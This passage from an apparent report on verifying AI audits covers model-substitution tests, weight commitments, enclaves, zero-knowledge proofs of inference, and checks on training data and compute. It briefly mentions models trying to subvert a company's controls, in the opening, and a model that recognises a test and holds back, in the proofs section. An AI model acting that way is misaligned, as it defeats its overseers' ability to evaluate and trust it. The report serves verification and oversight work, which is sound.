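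OpenAI agreed to two pilots in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will need that explanation because a finding of no subversion would be much stronger if the team had run its own tools on the weights than if it had only read OpenAI's results.

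## Confirming which model was tested without handing it over

An evaluation team inside OpenAI can examine a model on the company's own machines, but a customer who later buys access to that model receives only text. Sub-claim (a) in Heron 2's card concerns whether both are using the same model. They may not be, for reasons as ordinary as saving money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can cut costs without telling anyone. It can send requests to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights at lower precision, drop the start of a long conversation, or return a cached answer to a similar question.

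An outsider with both sets of weights could compare them, but developers won't share them, so researchers have looked for ways to identify a model without seeing its weights. Some of these methods also help verify sub-claim (b), that the developer ran the tests as described.

### Comparing batches of replies

The easiest check requires nothing from the developer except access to the public service. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor needs to compare large batches of replies rather than single replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each prompt from both.

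To measure how similar two replies to a prompt are, the auditor lays them side by side and counts the positions where they have the same character. The distance between the batches is then

D = (average similarity within the reference batch) + (average similarity within the service's batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

Suppose replies match at 20% of positions within the reference batch, at 22% within the service's batch, and at 18% when the auditor takes one from each. D is then 0.20 + 0.22 − 0.36 = 0.06. If both batches came from the same model, the three averages would be nearly equal and D would be close to zero. To check whether 0.06 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the replies, randomly split them into two new batches, and recalculate D, repeating this many times. If the original D is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the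 models differ, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as lower-precision weights or a hidden watermark. It caught every swap between models from different families, but swaps within a family were harder to detect. When Gao and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with the much smaller 8B version, a swap that would save a provider money, the test missed the difference a quarter of the time.

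In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 paid services, or endpoints, run by nine companies. Each offered one of four Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights of these models, the researchers could generate their own reference replies. Eleven of the endpoints differed from the reference. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per endpoint, chance would account for less than one of them. Each test cost under $1.

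All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. These results don't prove dishonesty, because a wrongly set parameter would also change the replies. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change them. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

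Heron 2's weights aren't public, so its auditor has no independent reference. The auditor can save a batch of replies during the audit and later repeat the prompts on the public service, preferably from an account the company can't recognise. A large difference between the two sets of replies might reflect only new hidden instructions or sampling settings, so the auditor would still have to ask what had changed.

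A provider can also substitute another model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried output tests against random substitution and against providers that evade benchmarks. Song cites it for the finding that equality tests fail when a provider swaps the model on 20% of requests or fewer. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case by examining individual replies. An unusual but legitimate setting makes the whole batch slightly more or less typical of the claimed model, while occasional substitution produces a few very untypical replies. The method detected low rates of substitution with few queries. A checker presumably still needs the claimed model, or someone who has it, to judge what is typical.

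### Recomputing a sample

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a cooperating provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's activations to each reply. A checker who has the weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the activations with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the words of an existing text at once. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for storing the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The method made no errors in the paper's experiments.

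The comparison has to allow for small differences because GPUs, the chips that run most large models, give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A tiny difference can occasionally change a word and everything after it. *DiFR* (2025) is designed for this problem. According to Song, it has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, or compares compressed activations, and it distinguishes models stored at 4-bit precision from the originals almost perfectly.

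These methods suit a government institute that holds a copy of the weights, or an auditor who can access them on the developer's servers. An ordinary customer of a closed model has neither a copy nor that access. The auditor also has to establish that the file on the servers is the one customers use, and a fixed name for the file helps with this.

### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic commitment provides that name. It is a short code that fixes a file, so that anyone can detect a later change without seeing the file itself. The developer passes the weights *W*, together with a random number *r*, through a hash function *H*, which turns a file of any size into a code of perhaps 256 bits:

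c = H(W, r).

Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. A developer who wanted two models with the same 256-bit code, one to show the auditor and one to sell, would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, more than any computer could make. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. Without it, someone who suspected that Heron 2 was an unaltered copy of a public model could hash the public weights and compare the codes.

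For Heron 2, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before the audit, the developer calculates *c* and publishes it somewhere it can't later edit, such as a public log.
2. The auditor hashes the weights on the machine that will run the tests, using the *r* that the developer supplies, and confirms that the result is *c*. The audit report then names *c* as well as "Heron 2".
3. A customer who buys access months later receives a reply, along with evidence that the model behind *c* produced it, and looks up *c* in the audit report.

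The third step is the difficult one because a customer can't hash weights that stay on someone else's computer. A commitment alone therefore doesn't show which weights are running, but it does make a false claim specific enough to check later. If an employee, an inspector or a court obtains the weights that the company was selling access to, one calculation will show whether they match the commitment.

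The commitment also has to cover Heron 2's filters and hidden instructions. If it covered only the weights, the developer could change the filters and instructions without changing *c*. Legitimate updates also change *c*, so the developer has to publish a new code after each one, and customers can see that the audit predates it.

Auditors can use commitments for sub-claim (b). If they publish a code for the test questions and marking rules before the test, nobody can later swap hard questions for easy ones without detection, and the questions about biological weapons stay secret. A regulator who sees the questions afterwards can confirm that they are the originals.

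A developer that wants to reveal one part of a committed file can use a Merkle tree, which hashes the file in small blocks, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. With a million blocks, about 20 extra codes are enough to prove that a given block belongs to the file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses such trees for spot checks. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers of a computation, then reveals a few of them along with the weights that connect them. The client downloads 3.4 megabytes and checks the result in about 12 milliseconds. Spot checks are a deterrent, but they can miss errors elsewhere in the computation, and each one reveals a few weights.

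### Enclaves that report what they run

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. It can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running, which could supply the evidence missing from the third step.

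The signature relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip and that nobody should be able to extract. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the firmware, then the program loaded into the enclave, and signs the hashes with its key. A customer uses the manufacturer's public key to check that a genuine chip signed the hashes, then compares them with published ones to learn which program is running. If that program hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed statement can include *c*. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) adds public logs of the certificates and code changes, so that auditors can check later what ran on a given day.

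Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a protocol for safety tests between parties that don't trust each other. The developer sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and marking program. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single overall result. It signs that result together with the codes for the model, the questions and the marking program, and the signed statement goes into a public log.

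When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave fetches the record and runs only weights that match it. It signs each reply together with the audit result. Heron 2's developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them. The auditor never sees the weights, and the customer gets evidence for both (a) and (b).

Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype by running Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which work with CPUs but not GPUs, and sending it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure compares a CPU with a GPU and leaves out the cost of the enclave itself.

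Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Nvidia's H100 chips have their own enclave features. Song, again drawing on Cai and colleagues, reports that using them reduces speed by 2.9% when the chip serves 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it serves one.

Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. Under their protocol, an enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the full one, so a developer could audit the small version and sell the large one. But the attestation proves only where the small model came from. The two evidently don't behave identically, so customers of the large model still couldn't be sure that the audit results applied to it, which is a milder form of the problem the protocol was meant to solve.

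Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In the prototype, that is Amazon, which also owns the data centre. Running the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves would make a false result harder to produce, but a break-in at any one enclave could expose the weights. Researchers have published attacks on enclave hardware, and Nvidia's H100 documentation, as quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the chip's protections.

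Model size is another obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes. Even so, large developers are interested in enclaves. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing "private inference", following white papers on it from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Private inference is mainly meant to keep customers' prompts confidential. A certificate issued for that purpose may identify the code but not the weights, so an auditor should ask for it to include *c*.

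### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than trust in a chip, to convince a checker that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the inputs. For a language model, the developer proves a statement of this form: "I know weights *W* and a number *r* such that H(W, r) = c, and running the model with *W* on prompt *x* gives reply *y*." The checker sees *c*, *x*, *y* and the proof. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) explains that the user learns the output is correct while the owner keeps the weights secret. Depending on the system, the checker may also learn the model's general design, such as its number of layers.

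Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a checker can verify these multiplications with an old shortcut, without repeating them. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. Redoing it the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *v*, multiply *B* by *v*, multiply *A* by the result, and see whether this equals *C* times *v*. That takes about 3n² multiplications, or 300 million instead of a trillion when *n* is 10,000. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will agree only by luck, and the chance of that shrinks as the range of random numbers grows.

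Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, in which the checker queries commitments to the tables without seeing the tables themselves. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of the random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing by luck.

Producing the proof takes far more computation than checking it, which until recently ruled the method out for large models. Gao and colleagues dismissed it in 2024, citing a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. In the same year, South and colleagues proposed zero-knowledge proofs for whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*. A developer would prove each of the model's outputs on a test and bundle the proofs into a certificate for the final score. Schnabl and colleagues considered that approach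 orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

The zkLLM system, also from 2024, was the first in this group to handle a model with billions of parameters (weights). Progress since then has been fast but uneven. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve on ordinary processors, where a small model from 2019 still took minutes. Two systems published in November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, do much better on GPUs. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from universities and industry and announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) gives its main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

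| System | Model | Proving time | Weights stay hidden | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, on one GPU | Yes | Song; *DiFR* |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion | About 2,646 seconds per token | Yes | *DiFR* |
| DeepProve (measured in 2026) | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads | Yes | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
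| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | About 110 tokens a second, on one GPU | Yes | Pogorelec |

The rows use different hardware and text lengths, so they give only a rough comparison. Each Sable proof discloses a little about the computation, so the system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

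With FlashProve, the developer spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, after which the commitment can serve roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes a checker about 17 seconds to verify. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

A 72-fold overhead is too much for every customer reply, but an audit only has to cover the test questions. Suppose Heron 2 were the size of Maverick and each of the test's 600 questions, together with its answer, fitted into 1,024 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, one GPU could process the whole test in about an hour and a half. The proofs would take up 11 gigabytes, and a checker could verify them in under three hours.

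Sampling could protect customers. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, and a checker demanded proofs for 300 replies picked at random after the provider had sent them, the checker would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one reply from the other model. For a service that sends a million replies, those 300 proofs would add about 2% to the computing bill.

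### What the proof leaves out

A system can prove less than it seems to. By Solberg's account, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the single most likely next token in a text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. That setting doesn't check random sampling, and a provider could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof of the shorter one. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. Solberg built Sable, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it is specific enough for others to check.

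A more awkward gap for sub-claim (a) is that these proofs work on whole numbers, while models normally run on rounded fractions, so the developer first has to build a whole-number version of the model. In Sable, that version's preferred next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Scores on ordinary tests may hardly change. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. But a proof about the whole-number version doesn't cover the original, so a developer that wants the benefit of the proof has to sell the whole-number version.

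Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the substitution. His FlashProve-Next, which isn't an Anthropic project despite its name, leaves the normal model running, records its intermediate results and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error. In one set of trials, it rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including compressed weights, skipped layers and an altered hidden prompt. But its guarantee is looser. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating is cruder, since a provider that switches to a cheaper model usually does so for a whole reply. The largest model with a full set of checks had 0.6 billion parameters and took about seven and a half minutes of GPU time per reply.

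Software errors could undermine any of these systems. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights. It also supplied a slow reference checker written in Lean. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and people still have to manually audit the program that produces the proofs.

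### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What a checker must trust | Cost | Largest model handled | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | The reference replies are genuine, and the provider doesn't recognise the checker | Under $1 per endpoint | Any model on sale; 70 billion parameters in the 2024 audit | Usable now, but weak against partial substitution |
| Commitment | The hash function, and whoever confirmed which file it covers | One pass through the file | Any size | Usable now, but needs another method to link it to replies |
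| Secure enclave | The chip's manufacturer, its keys and the physical security of the machine | 48 times the GPU price in the prototype; 3–15% less speed on an H100 | 8 billion parameters in the audit prototype; models of several terabytes remain impractical | On sale for smaller models; OpenAI is testing a related service |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software | 72–94 times normal GPU use | 400 billion parameters | Open-source prototype |

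Most audits today could sensibly combine a published commitment, an auditor who hashes the weights in person, and repeated comparisons of replies after release. This costs little and would catch careless substitution, but it might miss a determined cheat. Enclaves and proofs, the kind of tool reserved for the top of the AI Assurance Levels, become worthwhile when the auditor can't rely on the company's good faith.

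Developers have their own reasons to build these proofs. Anthropic points to attackers who might tamper with a model's output on its way to the user, and a company worried about insiders would want the same protection. Researchers are also extending them to claims about training, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

These methods can at best establish that a stated computation ran on a stated model, not that the computation was a good test. Heron 2's developer could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the committed weights produced those 600 answers to those 600 questions without adding any support for sub-claim (c). The questions might have been too easy, or the marking too lenient. The model might also have recognised the test and held back, in which case the same weights could behave differently for a customer even if every reply came with a valid proof.

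## Checking claims about training and computing power

A proof that certain weights produced a certain reply does not show where the weights came from. Two sub-claims on Heron 2's card concern that history: (d) that training used about 10²⁶ operations and left out research on dangerous pathogens, and (e) that the company uses no other model of similar ability. The evidence for both is in data centres and company records.

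### Why computing power is easier to count

A training program or a dataset fits on disks that one person could carry, and copying it leaves the original unchanged. The chips that train large models are expensive physical objects with serial numbers. They use a lot of electricity, and each can do a limited number of operations per second. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier can account for computing power, or compute, less intrusively than for electricity, which has too many other uses, or for data and algorithms, which take up too little space.

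Counting AI chips as they leave the factory would mean watching only a few factories, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML alone builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms produce the fast memory that goes with them.

### Balancing the account

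Suppose Heron 2's developer owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an auditor examines the 90 days in which the company trained the model. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the auditor assumes that they reach 40% of their top speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chips could have done

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The card reports a run of 10²⁶, which leaves two thirds of the total to explain. There may be an innocent explanation. The same chips may have answered customers' questions, run small experiments, tested models or written text for later training. Some may have stood idle, or worked on a training run that failed. The auditor asks for a figure for each use, and for records to check it against. The company's answer might look like this:

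| Use | Operations | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2's final training run | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Model size, amount of training text, job logs |
| Answering customers | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Bills for about 50 trillion tokens |
| Research experiments | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | Job logs, and a sample of the jobs themselves |
| A training run that failed | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | Saved weights and engineers' notes |
| Unexplained | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | None |

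Two rules of thumb help check the larger rows. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. If Heron 2 uses a trillion weights for each token and trained on 17 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the figure on its card. At two operations per weight, the computing done for customers amounts to 50 trillion tokens, and the company should have billing records for them.

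The unexplained tenth is more than ten times the compute that Google used for PaLM, a leading model of 2022, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts at 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. An account with this gap could reveal a second model trained from scratch at the scale of Heron 2, but not a copy of Heron 2 with its refusals fine-tuned away. The account also covers only these chips and these 90 days. A model that the company trained a year earlier, or on rented chips, would show up only through the much smaller amount of compute needed to run it.

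The assumed 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. If the true average were 35%, the total would fall to 2.7 × 10²⁶ and the unexplained part would disappear. A dishonest developer could hide a run by claiming that its declared work had been inefficient.

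As one remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours and crediting each declared job only with the hours that efficient software would have needed. At 40% utilisation, Heron 2's training accounts for 69 million of the company's 216 million chip-hours, however long the company says the training took. But an honest company with slow software will look as if it is hiding something.

The auditor and the developer also have to agree on what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing those answers uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question. A developer may also use one model to write training text for the next. The card's figure of 10²⁶ could include all of this computation or none of it, so two honest companies could report very different figures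 for similar work.

### Watching the chips from outside

The company writes its own job logs, so an auditor who suspects deliberate deception needs a measurement that the company doesn't control. A power meter is one option, but converting power into operations is difficult because operations per watt vary with the type of calculation and the chip's temperature and age. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

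A sensor may be more useful for recognising the type of work than for counting operations. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector was trained only on the declared work, which was serving a model and standing idle, and it flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously over a test day, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

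Other researchers have instead trained classifiers on labelled examples of training and other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that these classifiers had not been shown to resist deliberate evasion, and that they become less accurate when a developer splits training across several providers. Kimpson summarises two studies from 2026 that did test evasion. The classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but when training was disguised in one way they had not seen before, the detection rate fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. In the second study, adding a test for each update of the weights raised the rate to at least 98%.

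Kimpson's detector avoids that problem but depends on an honest recording of the declared work. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can teach the detector to accept training as normal. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of declared work used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely. The detector still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault. The experiment also used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, a far smaller scale than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

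*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at the data centre's connection to the outside world. A record of all that traffic would help with (e), because an undeclared model's answers have to leave the data centre if staff elsewhere are to use them. But someone still has to match the traffic to declared jobs, and the method doesn't address chips that the company never declared.

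### Proving how a model was trained

Chip records can't settle the half of (d) that concerns the data, but a verifier can test it by repeating part of the training. Training is a long series of small steps, each of which starts from the weights the last one produced. Someone with the weights at one point, the next batches of examples and the settings can rerun the steps that follow and see what weights they produce.

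In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned this into a procedure, mainly to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it.

1. The developer saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which examples it used at each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.
2. The verifier compares neighbouring snapshots and selects the pairs with the largest changes between them.
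3. Starting from the earlier snapshot *Wₜ*, the verifier repeats the *k* steps on the recorded examples and gets *W′ₜ₊ₖ*.
4. The verifier accepts the stretch if *W′ₜ₊ₖ* is within a distance *δ* of the snapshot that the developer saved. The tolerance is necessary because chips introduce small random differences each time.

Jia and colleagues argued that a thief with only the final weights would have to work backwards through training, which would take at least as much computation as training honestly. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forgers could get by with less. Verifiers have to tolerate small random differences, so they also accept false steps that are small enough, and if they check only the largest changes, the rest of the record goes unexamined. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would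 require a better understanding of how training works. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as a problem for future work.

Shavit explains that auditing a developer is harder than catching someone who has stolen a model, because the developer has the genuine training record to work from and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to produce a false one.

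*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method for this harder case. The developer gives its data, code and the weights saved during training to the verifier. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset would then produce a completely different order, so the developer can't swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and keep the old saved weights.

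To check that the snapshots came from the declared data, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just seen. For a document *d* and a snapshot *W*, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M jumps at the first snapshot after the model trains on *d* and then slowly fades. The verifier samples 1% of the data and checks that the jumps come where the record says they should. This adds about 1.3% to the compute used in training, not counting any stretches that the verifier decides to repeat in full.

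In experiments mainly on a small version of GPT-2, the method detected records spliced together from two training runs, invented snapshots, and stretches of training in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data. Data that the developer secretly added is harder to detect, because the verifier can't check whether the model remembers a document without knowing that the document exists. Repeating the affected stretch of training would reveal the addition, since it would produce different weights, but the verifier has to choose the right stretch.

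The GPT-2 training run had 18 stretches. If a developer had added data to nine of them, a verifier who repeated five at random would have a more than 98% chance of hitting at least one of the nine. If the developer had added data to only one, the chance would be 28%. Adding a lot of data to one stretch makes the weights change by a suspicious amount, so the verifier knows where to look, but a modest addition might not change them enough to stand out.

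This is a serious problem for Heron 2. Five thousand papers on dangerous pathogens, at 10,000 tokens each, would make up about 0.0003% of its training text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions. The method could confirm that the developer used nearly all the data it declared and still miss the papers that the developer claims in the card to have removed.

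The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because it requires the developer to fix the data in advance, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training. A developer could therefore prove how it began training a model but have no comparable proof for the later stages, which may change the model's behaviour the most.

Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that statistical tests like these are poor at detecting added data. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training step. It links these records in a signed chain so that nobody can remove one without detection, and reruns a random selection of steps to check them. A verifier can then ask whether a particular document was in the training data. On a model with two billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19%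 and memory use by at most 11%.

For Heron 2, an auditor could look up known pathogen papers one by one, although a reworded copy presumably wouldn't match. The practical version of the system also assumes that the developer, who controls the computer, can't copy or alter the program that signs the entries. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard, one of the uses Liu and Sharma have in mind, but it is much less reasonable for a large company or a government with something to hide.

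A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would remove the need for such assumptions, but *zkLLMPoT* says this would take too much computation to be practical for language models. Its system instead proves how well the finished model predicts passages that the auditor chooses. Generating the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the operations that the system covers. Heron 2's auditor could submit passages from the excluded papers. Unusually good predictions would be a reason to doubt the card, but ordinary ones wouldn't prove that the papers had been left out of training.

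### Sampling chips

A developer can prove everything about the training run it declared while leaving another undisclosed. Shavit's scheme is meant to have chips record evidence of every large run, whether or not the owner reports it.

1. At random moments, the firmware (the chip's built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy. If the times were predictable, the owner could load false weights just beforehand.
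2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns which chips. They check the serial numbers, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer produces a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test it on a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, so that the training data and weights stay secret.

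Inspectors don't need to visit every chip, because any one of the thousands in a large run can expose it. Suppose 1% of a company's chips serve a hidden run. The chance that 300 chips picked at random include at least one of them is about 95%, by the same calculation as for a provider that secretly swaps models on 1% of its replies. This is nearly the same whether the company owns 10,000 chips or a million, as long as the share is 1%. A chip from the hidden run is also useless as evidence if it hasn't yet saved a snapshot. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot every ten days, so after 30 days about 5% of the chips would have none. If *q* is the share of chips in the hidden run, *f* the number of snapshots a day, *T* the number of days and *p* the desired chance of detection, the inspectors need to check

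s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips. With these numbers, that comes to 314.

The calculation depends on a complete register and reliable logs. If the company leaves the chips used for its hidden run off the register, inspectors could examine every listed chip and find nothing. If it disables the logging without leaving visible damage, inspectors could examine a chip used in the run without detecting it.

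Catching smaller runs also takes far more inspections, because they occupy a smaller share of the chips. By Shavit's figures, it takes about 60 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run slightly larger than Heron 2's among 100,000 chips within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3 × 10²³ operations, it takes about 24,000.

Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. If there were ten million chips, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 people, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs. But Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspections if the rest of Shavit's assumptions held.

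Shavit presents the scheme as a design with open problems. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware has no straightforward way to detect whether it should be saving weights. Shavit expects that, until someone solves this, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

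### Building checks into the hardware

Other proposals would have the hardware check the work as it happens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a security system for AI chips called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the system's main components as a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure, which manufacturers could build into new hardware or add to existing chips. Baker and colleagues discuss a related use, in which devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and check whether it matches the declared work.

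Some versions could block a forbidden training run as well as report it. That would make cheating much harder, but it would also give whoever sets the rules power over other people's computers. A device that reads traffic between chips is also an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal a model. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. Shavit leaves out personal computers because policing them would require unacceptable surveillance.

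Location verification requires much less. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. This could reveal that an owner had moved chips out of a declared data centre to another country. It does not show what the chips are computing, and it fails if someone extracts the signing key. Seven of the eight international schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, which such checks could help keep accurate.

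None of this is ready for use against someone determined to cheat. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that several things still had to be developed, including tamper-proof enclosures, suitable network devices and reliable ways to interpret the intercepted data. They expected that cheats could get around the technical checks until research had made substantial progress. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished.

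### Agreements between states

A government that signs a treaty with a rival needs evidence that is reliable even if the rival's companies and officials work together to deceive it. It has no contract with the companies, as a private auditor does, and can't go to court as a regulator can.

Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions that closely match the ones about Heron 2. Did the declared training and use happen as described? Did it comply with the rules? Did the known data centres do any other large-scale work? Does the country have large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that it didn't declare? A cheat needs to defeat the checks on only one question and will choose the weakest, so excellent evidence on three doesn't make up for poor evidence on the fourth.

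They then describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network devices | Outside hardware intercepts data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
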